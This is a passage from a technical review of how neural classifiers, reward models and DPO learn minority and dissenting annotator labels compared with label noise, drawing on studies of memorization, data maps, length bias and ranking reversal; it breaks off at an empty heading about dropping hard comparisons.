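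One test of this explanation rescaled the two gradients to equal length at every step. The drop disappeared, and after about 200 passes the model had outperformed anything ordinary training achieved in 3,500. This worked only when each step used the whole dataset, whereas in practice each step uses a small batch. A batch of 64 with a 10% minority contains about six minority examples, so their average gradient is roughly three times as noisy as the majority's. Rescaling makes that gradient longer but no more accurate. Putting equal numbers from both classes in each batch fixed both the unequal lengths and the extra noise, and it removed the drop.

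### When a smaller group comes first

Francazi and colleagues stress that the ratio of the gradients governs learning, and that group size is only one influence on that ratio. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) show that another influence, how much a group's inputs vary, can lead a model to learn the smaller group first. They analyze a linear classifier trained on two groups that follow slightly different rules. Early in training, the classifier learns faster on the group whose inputs vary more, almost regardless of that group's size. Size matters more later, so the larger group can overtake the smaller one.

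The same crossing occurred in a small neural network trained to detect rotated digits. One group supplied only 10% of the examples but had much stronger pixel values. The network fitted this group better at first and the larger group better later. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, changing the groups' shares made almost no difference for most of training.

In preference data, the equivalent of strong pixel values might be a preference based on an obvious feature. A small group that always wants shorter answers could be easier to learn than a large one that rewards subtle factual accuracy. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives some support for this, using simulated preference data in which groups differed in size and in how hard their preferences were to learn. The worst-off group did noticeably worse when the weights corrected only for group size than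 when they adapted to each group's current loss.

### From rare classes to annotators

A distinguishable minority has its own inputs, just as a rare digit has its own images. Hidden dissent on the same pair has no inputs of its own, so in the 80/20 example the model has no separate component to learn later.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) found that classifiers first learn the overall frequency of each label and ignore the input, which favors the common classes. Giving every response the same score does not help a reward model, however, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. The closest equivalent for a reward model is a rule that ignores the prompt and the annotator, such as "longer is better". Early training improves the fit to minority annotators who agree with that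 rule, so the initial drop in fit should mainly affect those whose preferences contradict it.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with preference data in *PAFO*. They simulated 500 users with 20 comparisons each. The majority preferred one of two styles (60% and 25% of all users), and the minority preferred one of three other styles (5% each). They trained reward models based on Qwen3-4B for one pass through the data.

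| Training method | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| With a learned vector for each user | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, with extra weight on minority labels | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| The same, then further training on minority labels only | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Giving the model a vector that identifies the user more than doubled minority accuracy, which confirms how much depends on whether the model can tell users apart. The minority still remained almost nine points behind the majority. Further training on minority labels closed this gap but made the majority's accuracy collapse, so the inputs contained enough information to fit the minority better. PAFO, which trains a specialist model for each group and then combines them, also improved minority accuracy, but without the collapse in majority accuracy, so the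 gap wasn't a fixed limit of using a single model.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to common preferences producing more frequent and more consistent gradients. Their results fit that explanation but don't show which preferences the model learned first, because they measured accuracy only at the end of training. Giving the model a user identifier doesn't guarantee a good fit to the minority either, since two other personalized methods reached only 31% and 34% accuracy for that group.

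### What large models may change

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This can help a model learn patterns that make up a small share of the data. When Kunstner and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2, plain gradient descent made almost no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. But a language model has separate output parameters for each word, which Adam can scale separately. A reward model has a single output for everyone, so Adam may help minority annotators less. The digit classifier above also used Adam and still learned the majority first.

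*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) shows that Adam can learn rare and common facts evenly when their internal representations don't overlap, but may not when they do. Muon, a newer optimizer, learned them evenly in both cases. It takes steps of about equal size along every singular direction of the gradient. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) tested Muon on digits whose color matched the label in 99% of training images. The model improved on the exceptions much earlier with Muon than with two other optimizers. In their linear analysis, gradient descent and a simplified form of Muon reach the same solution, so the choice of optimizer affects only when the model learns the minority pattern.

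Pretraining may also change the order in which patterns are learned, because a reward model starts with features that already separate languages and topics. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows that learning curves change from sigmoids to exponentials as a network moves from building new features to reusing existing ones. The $\sqrt{R}$ rule may not hold in fine-tuning, because it is based on features growing from almost nothing. If the existing features already separate two groups well, the majority's labels should interfere less with the minority's.

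In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, for the related task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, sentences that share most of their words usually follow from each other, and the minority examples are the exceptions. Overall accuracy leveled off after about five passes through the data, but accuracy on the exceptions took about ten.

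In a separate test, the two sentences in each pair shared most of their words, but the second followed from the first in only half of the pairs. A copy of the network without pretraining scored 50% after fine-tuning, no better than chance, while the best pretrained model scored 77%. When the researchers removed the exceptions from the training data, most pretrained models fell to near chance. Pretraining helped the models learn from a few minority examples, but it didn't remove the delay or the need for those examples.

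Developers rarely train a reward model for ten passes over the same data. The technical report *Command A* (2025) describes reward models whose performance collapsed on the second pass. The developers therefore limited the first stage of training to one pass over about 4 million comparisons, or roughly 3,900 steps. On such a schedule, the model has to learn a minority pattern from examples it sees only once.

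## Are dissenting labels memorized last, as wrong labels are?

Dissenting labels and wrong labels both contradict what a model would predict from the other labels in the training set. Research on wrong labels is older and larger than research on minority annotators, and its best-known finding is that networks fit correct labels first and wrong ones later. They fit the wrong ones by memorization, which means the model fits a training label that it would not predict if that example were left out. If dissenting labels behaved the same way, a model would fit minority annotators last, one label at a time. But this order has exceptions, and dissenting labels resemble wrong ones only in some respects.

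### Patterns first, exceptions later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs after replacing 20% to 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on correctly labeled test images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

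In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, trained a standard image network, and tracked its predictions on the mislabeled images. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, but later it switched to the wrong labels it had been given. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) treats this order as well established and repeats the usual explanation that correct labels push the parameters in a consistent direction, while the effects of random labels partly cancel out.

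Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier behaves this way. Their data form two clusters, centered at $+v$ and $-v$, and each example $x_i$ also has a large random component of its own. Let $\tilde y_i = \pm 1$ be the label the classifier is given and $p_i$ the probability it assigns to that label. Each training step then moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\,\tilde y_i\,x_i .$$

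If 20% of the labels are wrong, the forces along $v$ work as they did in the 80/20 example. The correct labels outweigh the wrong ones at first, so the classifier moves towards the true rule and gets better at predicting the true labels, even on the mislabeled examples.

These forces balance once the classifier gives the true class a probability of 80%. But training doesn't end there, because each example's random component lets the classifier adjust that example's prediction along a direction that barely affects its predictions for other examples. The theorem covers cases where the number of dimensions is between the number of correctly labeled examples and the total number of examples. In these cases, the classifier has enough of these directions to memorize every wrong label.

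When a contested pair has several votes, they all share the same input, so the model has no private direction along which to memorize Carla's vote separately from Ana's. But in datasets with one vote per pair, such as PRISM and Anthropic HH, a model could in principle memorize Carla's labels individually without learning that she prefers short answers.

The explanation based on cancellation also carries over poorly to comparisons. Random errors in CIFAR-10 are spread over nine wrong classes, but a comparison has only one other answer, so a careless annotator and a principled dissenter who both reject the majority's choice give the same label.

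### Treating a high loss as a sign of error

If networks fit correct labels first, the examples with the highest loss early in training are probably mislabeled. Many methods for cleaning data during training rely on this small-loss assumption. In co-teaching, for example, two networks train side by side, and each learns only from examples on which the other has a small loss. Liu and colleagues point out that the selected examples tend to be easy ones, from which the networks have little left to learn.

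The consequences are worse for a hidden minority. In the 80/20 example, the majority's labels end with a loss of 0.22 and the minority's with 1.61. Any cutoff between these values removes all the dissenting labels and keeps all the others. The data then look unanimous, so nothing limits the score gap, just as with majority-vote labels.

Liu and colleagues' method keeps every example but adds a term to the loss that holds the model close to its earlier predictions. This works well when those predictions are right and the labels are wrong. On a pair that annotators disagree on, the earlier prediction is usually the majority's preference, so the term would reduce the influence of the minority's labels on the model.

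### Human errors have patterns too

Most of these experiments used random errors, which people rarely make. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowdworkers to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, about 18% of individual labels are wrong, compared with 9% after a majority vote. A deliberately difficult version, which uses a wrong label wherever any worker gave one, has 40% errors.

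Workers often confused trucks with cars, and animals with other animals. Their errors also depended on the image. When the researchers sorted the deer pictures into five clusters of similar images, the workers' mistakes differed from cluster to cluster. The researchers then generated artificial errors that confused each pair of classes at the same overall rate but were spread evenly over the images. A network trained on the difficult version of the human labels scored 77.7% on correctly labeled test images, nine points lower than one trained on the matching artificial errors. The network trained on human errors also became highly confident in wrong answers more easily.

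Wei and colleagues attribute this to workers making their mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. If workers make the same mistake on similar images, the wrong labels share a pattern that a network can learn like any other. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) similarly observed in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* that mislabeled images from web searches look more like correct examples of their labeled class than randomly mislabeled images do.

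Realistic label errors hurt some methods that rely on the learning order more than others. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) notes that these methods often work better on random errors than on realistic ones. In Wei and colleagues' comparison on the difficult version, a variant of co-teaching lost 2.6 points when human errors replaced artificial ones, but Liu and colleagues' method gained 1.6. Early predictions can therefore remain useful even when a high loss has become a less reliable sign of error.

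Some of the labels counted as errors were accurate. In a companion dataset with 100 classes, several pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", so an annotator who chose "man" counts as wrong. A dissenting annotator can be counted as wrong in the same way when developers treat the majority's choice as the truth.

### When wrong labels came first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order, with accuracy rising faster at first on wrong labels than on correct ones. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The training set contained half of all possible sums, with some answers replaced by random wrong ones, and each update used the whole set. Wrong labels had the early lead with all three optimizers tested, and the lead was larger when fewer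 labels were wrong.

Their explanation uses the gradients of the two groups. Let $G_c$ and $G_w$ be the summed gradients of the correct and wrong labels, and $N_c$ and $N_w$ the numbers of examples. For small steps, the average loss in each group falls at a rate proportional to

$$s_c = \frac{\langle G_c,\; G_c+G_w\rangle}{N_c}, \qquad s_w = \frac{\langle G_w,\; G_c+G_w\rangle}{N_w}.$$

Liu and Lu found that the two gradients partly opposed each other, but both rates were positive and $s_w$ was larger. Suppose there are 95 correct labels and 5 wrong ones, the squared lengths of $G_c$ and $G_w$ are 100 and 20, and their inner product is −10. Then $s_c$ is 90/95 ≈ 0.95 and $s_w$ is 10/5 = 2, so the loss on a wrong label falls about twice as fast. If the squared length of $G_w$ were 11, $s_w$ would be only 0.2, and the loss on a correct label would fall faster.

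Being a small group is therefore not enough, because a small group usually also has a short gradient. The numerator of $s_w$ is positive when $1 + C\cos\alpha > 0$, the same condition that determines whether a minority class has an initial drop. Under this formula, the smaller group can be ahead or behind, depending on the lengths of the gradients and the angle between them.

The addition task may itself favor the wrong labels. For a given first number, each answer is correct for exactly one second number. If a network at first uses only the first number, a correct label gets support from its own example and almost no others. A wrong label gets support from its own example and, about half the time, from the training example for which that answer is correct. This advantage shrinks as the share of wrong labels grows, which matches what Liu and Lu observed. The networks also learned the rule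 of addition only long after they had fitted the training data, so no easily learned pattern helped them fit the correct labels earlier.

Liu and Lu argue that the effect extends beyond arithmetic, because a network trained on MNIST also matched more of the wrong labels than the correct ones after its first update. The last column of the table shows how many wrong labels a network would match if it had learned nothing about them and they were spread evenly over the other nine digits.

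| Share of wrong labels | Update | Correct labels matched | Wrong labels matched | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

The figures are very close to chance. After one update, the network was unusually bad at recognizing digits, and a network that rarely gives the right answer will match a random wrong label slightly more often than chance. The MNIST result is therefore weak evidence that the network had fitted any wrong labels. The arithmetic result is much stronger, and one clear exception is enough to show that the usual order is only a tendency.

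The exception may matter little for reward models. Liu and Lu expect it to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different wrong labels and their influence on the model doesn't accumulate. Reward models usually train on small batches and start with pretrained features, and both favor the usual order, in which wrong labels are memorized last. But if a minority is distinguishable, a model can learn its judgments as a pattern instead of memorizing them.

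### Data maps

Researchers can also track how a model learns each label. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced "data maps", which place every training example on two axes. With $p_e$ as the probability that the model gives to the example's label after pass $e$ of $E$,

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e-\text{confidence}\big)^2}.$$

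Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous for the model. Three invented labels show where dissenting labels might fall among these categories.

| Label | Probability after passes 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error, not memorized | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
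| Hidden minority's vote | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distinguishable minority's vote, learned late | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The model fits careless errors and minority annotators' labels at almost the same point in training, unless it can identify the minority from its inputs.

To test whether hard-to-learn examples are mislabeled, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset of commonsense puzzles, and retrained the model. Confidence in the flipped labels dropped, and a simple classifier could identify them perfectly from confidence alone. However, they had flipped only the labels of easy examples, where an error stands out most.

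They then applied the classifier to the original labels and checked samples by hand. Of the WinoGrande examples it flagged, 67% were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of those it did not flag. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. These figures count errors and ambiguous cases together, so they don't show how often a flagged label was wrong. In SNLI, low confidence often coincided with disagreement among the human annotators.

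### Minority votes on toxic language

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, used data maps to study dissent directly in three datasets where several people had judged whether each social media post was offensive or hateful. For each dataset, they trained a model on one combined label per post and compared its confidence in that label with the share of annotators who agreed with the majority.

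They then trained a second model, DisCo, on every individual vote. DisCo takes the text and an annotator's identity and predicts that person's label, so the same post can have several confidence values. They trained both models for five passes over the data.

| Dataset | Posts | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Correlation, pooled model | Correlation, DisCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Domain Agreement | 10,440 | 819 | 64 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
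| Social Bias Inference | 45,318 | 307 | 479 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 | 7,912 | 17 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The pooled model was less confident about posts that divided annotators, even though it had seen none of the individual votes. Posts near the boundary probably resemble others with the opposite label. But correlations of this size mean annotator agreement accounts for only 14% to 20% of the variation in the model's confidence.

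The more important result for minority annotators is that, in all three datasets, DisCo's confidence was clearly lower for votes that differed from the majority than for votes that matched it. DisCo was given the identity of the annotator who cast each vote, but this did not remove the gap. Anand and colleagues suggest this could be because some minority votes are mistakes or because the model's design makes individual views hard to learn.

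The result is consistent with models learning dissenting labels late, but it doesn't establish the order. Confidence is averaged over all five passes, so a label learned on the fourth pass can have the same confidence as one the model partly learned on the first pass and never learned any better. Separate confidence values for each pass would distinguish the two cases.

### A reversal that selection can produce

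Anand and colleagues also looked at just the posts where the pooled model's confidence in the combined label was below 0.5. On these posts, the pattern reversed in all three datasets, and DisCo was more confident in minority votes than in majority votes. The researchers conclude that DisCo extracts valuable information from votes that pooling discards.

However, selecting posts this way could produce the reversal by itself. Two of the datasets have only two labels, so if the pooled model gives the majority's label an average probability below 0.5, it gives the minority's label an average above 0.5. The selected posts are therefore those whose text had already led one model to favour the minority's label. A second model trained on the same texts would probably favour it too, whether or not it used the annotators' identities.

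Suppose a model ignores annotators' identities. Annotators split four to one on each of 100 posts, and the model gives the majority's label a probability of 0.8 on 90 of the posts and 0.3 on the other 10.

| | All 100 posts | The 10 posts below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in majority votes | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Average confidence in minority votes | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The full reversal appears even though this model cannot distinguish between annotators. In practice, DisCo and the pooled model would not agree perfectly, so selection would produce a smaller effect. A fair test would be to train a third model on every vote, without annotator identities, and compare its confidence on the same posts. Anand and colleagues did not run this comparison, so we don't know how much of the reversal comes from learning individual views.

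The argument is weaker for Measuring Hate Speech, which has three labels, because a probability below 0.5 for one label doesn't put any other above 0.5. Its combined label also comes from a statistical score based on ten survey questions rather than a vote, and it is sometimes plainly odd. One post that used a homophobic slur and wished that its target would burn in hell had the combined label "supportive". DisCo was over 90% confident in the dissenting label, which the researchers also considered more suitable. In such cases, the pooled model's low confidence shows that the combined label is bad, and the dissenting annotator was right.

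Another of their tests gives better evidence that DisCo learned individual views. They counted the contested posts on which it gave each annotator's own label a probability above 0.5. A model can do this for two different labels only if it uses the annotators' identities. DisCo did so on a notable share of posts in the first two datasets, although on more than half it learned only one label confidently. In Measuring Hate Speech, it learned more than one label on only about 12% of contested posts, which the researchers attribute to the small number of labels per annotator. All these figures come from training data, so they may include some memorized votes.

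### Telling an error from a considered judgment

A label that the model learns slowly conflicts with what it has learned from the rest of the data. The cause could be a mistake, an unclear question or a firm minority view. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) divides variation in labels into item difficulty, annotator bias, temporary situational noise, and how a particular annotator relates to a particular item. Any of these could lower the model's confidence in a label, and a single training curve for each label can't separate them.

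How quickly a model memorizes a label also depends on its earlier training. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) further trained two networks on a single picture of a deer labeled "cat". The network previously trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels needed 99 steps to fit the wrong label, while the one previously trained on data with 50% label noise needed two. By the same reasoning, a reward model trained on near-unanimous data might be slow to fit a dissenting label that another model would fit at once.

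The most direct way to find out whether a label was a mistake is to ask the person who gave it. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs and explain each choice. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error only if the annotators who gave it rejected every explanation they had written for it. By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Annotators stood by the other 749, and many sentence pairs kept more than one valid label.

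Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could find the errors. Data maps and a related method based on training dynamics did substantially worse than people. They also did worse than GPT-4, which could read the text and judge whether a label made sense. This is the strongest evidence against using learning speed to decide which dissenting labels to discard, although the dataset was small and the task was not preference judgment.

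Consistency across items is another sign of a considered judgment. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained a separate add-on for each annotator, using hundreds of that person's labels and explanations. The outputs became easier to attribute to the right annotator, which would not happen if the differences between annotators were only random slips. Most preference datasets don't include explanations or repeated questions, but developers could use low confidence to choose which comparisons to show their annotators again.

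## What do reward models learn early, late and not at all?

Models learn preference data in much the same order as the classification data. They first learn patterns that cover many comparisons, such as a preference for longer answers, and fit the exceptions later or not at all. No study of this kind has followed individual annotators through training, so the evidence about minority annotators is indirect and comes from the kinds of comparisons that are hard for models to fit.

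### A consistent order

The most direct evidence on order comes from DPO. It minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss using the margin

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right),$$

which measures how much more the policy favors the chosen response than the starting model did. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, counted a comparison as learned from the step after which this margin stayed above 0.4, equivalent to a probability of 60%. They tracked 300 comparisons that were not in the training data, so a model could learn one only through a pattern it shared with others, not by memorizing its label. Across 40 runs, covering four models and ten training subsets for each, the models learned the comparisons in much the same order.

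Checking every comparison at every step takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues also tested a measure of difficulty that takes less. They trained a model on half of the data and calculated its loss on the other half. Ranking the comparisons by this "validation loss" gave almost the same order as ranking them by when they were learned, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. But validation loss comes from a finished model, so it can't distinguish comparisons the model would learn late from those it would never learn.

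The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rated the responses, so the learning order can't be used to tell when a model learns the preferences of a human minority. The definition of "learned" would also exclude close votes. A model that exactly matched a 55 to 45 split among annotators would have a margin of ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20, which is too small for either label to count as learned.

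### Why some preferences are quicker to learn

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) explains part of this order. Im and Li used DPO to train the final layer of Llama-2-7B to answer yes or no when asked whether it would say a given statement. Each personality trait or belief had 500 statements that fit it and 500 that did not. The loss fell faster for traits whose two sets of statements were further apart in the model's internal representation. Of five traits trained separately, "subscribes to Buddhism" had the largest distance and "subscribes to average utilitarianism" the smallest.

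Im and Li call this distance "preference distinguishability". The term refers to how differently the model represents preferred and rejected examples, not to whether a minority can be distinguished from other annotators.

The first training step shows why distance matters. For trait $i$, let $b_i$ be the average representation of the statements that fit minus the average of those that don't. At the start, every margin is zero and every error is one half, so the first update is proportional to $\bar b$, the average of $b_i$ over all traits. The improvement on trait $i$ is proportional to the dot product $\bar b \cdot b_i$. A trait improves quickly if its difference is large and points the same way as the others. When Im and Li trained two traits together, the loss fell faster for the one with the larger dot product.

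The calculation extends to groups of annotators if each group's difference, $b_g$, is weighted by its share of the labels, $s_g$. If the groups' differences are at right angles, group $g$ at first improves in proportion to $s_g\|b_g\|^2$. A group with 10% of the labels, whose preferred and rejected responses are three times as far apart as the majority's, therefore improves as fast as the majority at first, because 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 × 1². If the differences are opposed enough, the minority's dot product is negative and its fit gets worse at first, as it did for the Portuguese labels.

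Im and Li also prove that, when the statements within each set vary little, the model's decision rule improves at a rate at least proportional to the distance. But each of their statements had a single correct answer, so their experiments included no contested pairs.

### The length rule

Length is probably one of these quickly learned differences, because it is easy to detect and often points the same way across prompts. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed how much reward models of the time relied on length. They trained models based on Llama-7B for five passes over three datasets and averaged each comparison's margin over passes two to five. Most averages were close to zero and most margins changed little, so the models had barely learned most of the data.

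The researchers then grouped the comparisons by average margin. The higher the margin, the more often the preferred response was the longer one. The comparisons with the lowest margins were confident errors, where the model strongly favored the rejected response. In the overwhelming majority of these, the rejected response was the longer one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | human annotators | upvotes | language model |
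| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing the data by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with labels from recruited annotators, the reward model was only six points more accurate than the length rule. The longer response won only slightly more often, yet length came to dominate the reward model's scores. Balancing the training data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often reduced accuracy almost to chance.

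Carla's labels would be among the confident errors, because she always chooses the short response. But Singhal and colleagues did not group the errors by annotator, so the errors may have come from people who consistently like short answers or from people who usually prefer long ones. The rule also depends on the data. A reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons gave slightly higher scores to shorter responses (the correlation between length and score was about −0.3), so it would have put annotators who wanted fuller answers at a disadvantage.

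The averages leave out the first pass and combine the other four, so they can't show when the models learned the rule. They are better evidence of what the models failed to learn, because the confident errors remained after four more passes.

### Exceptions that models memorize

Reward models can also fit exceptions by memorizing them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this using counterfactual memorization. For a comparison $i$ and training set $D$,

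$$\text{CM}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[p_i \mid i \in D\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_i \mid i \notin D\big],$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the annotator's choice. If that probability averages 0.9 when the comparison is in the training data and 0.3 when it isn't, the score is 0.6. A score near zero can mean that the model predicts the label well either way or badly either way, so the researchers also examined the two probabilities separately.

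Verhoeven and colleagues drew 25 training subsets from PRISM and 25 from the English-language part of Community Alignment, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on each. Each comparison appeared in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets. To avoid leaking a person's preferences, they included or left out all of a user's comparisons together. Leaving out one of Carla's 280 labels would also remove the other 279, so her scores would reflect both memorization of single labels and anything the model had learned about her taste from her other labels. Scores varied much more within users than between them, which suggests that differences between users were not the main influence.

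The model assigned high probabilities to most comparisons whether or not it had trained on them, and few comparisons had high memorization scores. To see what distinguished the groups in PRISM, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few features, and had GPT-5 describe each feature.

| Probability when included | Probability when left out | Typical comparisons in PRISM |
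|---|---|---|
| High | High | The chosen response is long, neutral and does what the user asked |
| Medium to high | Low | The chosen response is very short, sometimes a single word |
| Medium | Medium | The responses take sides on politically charged topics |

A separate analysis, which predicted the scores from features of the responses and users, found a similar divide between compliance and refusal. The models predicted well when the user chose a response that complied with the request, but they had to memorize cases where the user chose a refusal. They also had to memorize cases where PRISM users chose responses that were not in English, or responses from language models that were generally less popular among the 21 in the dataset. A model would serve people with any of these preferences poorly if it had not trained on their labels.

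These results compare included labels with left-out ones at the end of training, not early steps with late ones. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained their models for longer than usual, making three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out comparisons was best after one. By the end, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A model trained for a single pass would have had less chance to memorize exceptions.

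### Strong preferences and divided opinions

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorized most where preferences were clearest. For PRISM comparisons in the training data, the models gave the user's preferred response a much higher probability when the user had rated the two responses further apart. The gap in ratings made little difference for comparisons left out of training. The researchers call this a misallocation because they think a good reward model would use general rules for easy comparisons and save memorization for subtle or controversial ones.

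Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method. The researchers added a term to the PRISM loss that depended on the gap between the user's ratings, so the loss treated strong and weak preferences differently. They took the term from Llama 2, whose developers reported that it helped when the two responses were clearly different and hurt when they were similar.

Community Alignment has no such ratings, so the researchers estimated the gap from how different users voted on the same prompt. A clear preference in this dataset therefore means that users agreed. When users were divided, the models fitted their choices worse, whether or not those choices were in the training data, and training on those choices helped less.

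A model that scores responses the same way for every annotator would produce this result however it used its capacity. On a pair that splits annotators 80 to 20, a perfectly calibrated model gives the annotators' choices an average probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The average is 0.5 on an evenly split pair and can approach 1 on a unanimous one. Poor fit to divided votes is therefore weak evidence that the model wasted its capacity on easy comparisons. Leaving a user out of training also doesn't hide a shared pair from the model, because other people's votes on it can remain in the training data, and most of those votes contradict a dissenter's.

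Each pair in PRISM had only one vote, so conflicting votes on the same pair could not prevent memorization. Yet after three passes the models fitted the labels on political topics only moderately. In five runs of ten passes, the training loss kept dropping at the start of each pass, which Verhoeven and colleagues take as a sign that the model had memorized all the data. The models could thus learn these labels in principle, but not within a normal training run.

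The political result is also tentative. It comes from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and PRISM can't confirm that people disagreed about these pairs.

### Users with less formal education

The clearest difference between groups of people was in Community Alignment, where users with at most secondary education supplied 22% of the comparisons. The reward models fitted these users' choices worse than other people's even after training on them, and worse still when these users were left out of training. One would expect this pattern from a minority whose preferences differ from the general rule, and it appeared even though the models never received anyone's education level as an input.

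However, users' education was almost inseparable from how they joined the study. The dataset's creators recruited a second wave specifically to include more users with less education. Nearly all users in that wave had at most secondary education, while very few in the first wave did. The poor fit could reflect different preferences, or something else about the second wave, such as how carefully its members answered. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or conversation topics, but this doesn't separate the two explanations. Comparing users with the same education across waves would help, although the first wave has few less-educated users to compare.

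### Rankings that DPO rarely reverses

DPO faces a further obstacle because its margin, unlike a separate reward model's, measures change from the starting model. The margin can therefore be positive while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO rarely reverses such rankings, even when the starting model's error is small.

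The loss function explains why. Suppose the starting model's log-probability for the rejected response is $c$ higher than for the chosen one. To reverse the ranking, DPO must raise the margin above $\beta c$, which means reducing the loss on that comparison below

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c) = \log\big(1+e^{-\beta c}\big).$$

Log-probabilities add up over a response, so large gaps are common. If two 100-token responses differ by an average of 0.2 per token, $c$ is 20.

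| Gap in the starting model, $c$ | Loss needed at $\beta = 0.1$ | Loss needed at $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.668 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.598 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.474 |

In DPO, every comparison starts with a loss of 0.693, whether or not the starting model ranks it correctly, so wrong rankings get no extra weight at first. The updates shrink as the margin grows. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time the ranking is about to reverse. A smaller $\beta$ makes reversal easier because the same margin then requires a larger change in the probabilities.

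This can help or hurt minority annotators. On the 80/20 pair, the best margin is 1.39 in the majority's favor, which at $\beta = 0.1$ shifts the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities by 13.9. If the starting model favored the minority's response by 20, the policy would still favor it by 6.1 after perfect training. But if a distinguishable minority wants something that the starting model gives low probability, DPO may improve the margins on that minority's labels for a long time without changing which response the policy makes more likely. A researcher who tracked only whether the margins were positive would miss this.

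### Should developers drop the hard comparisons?

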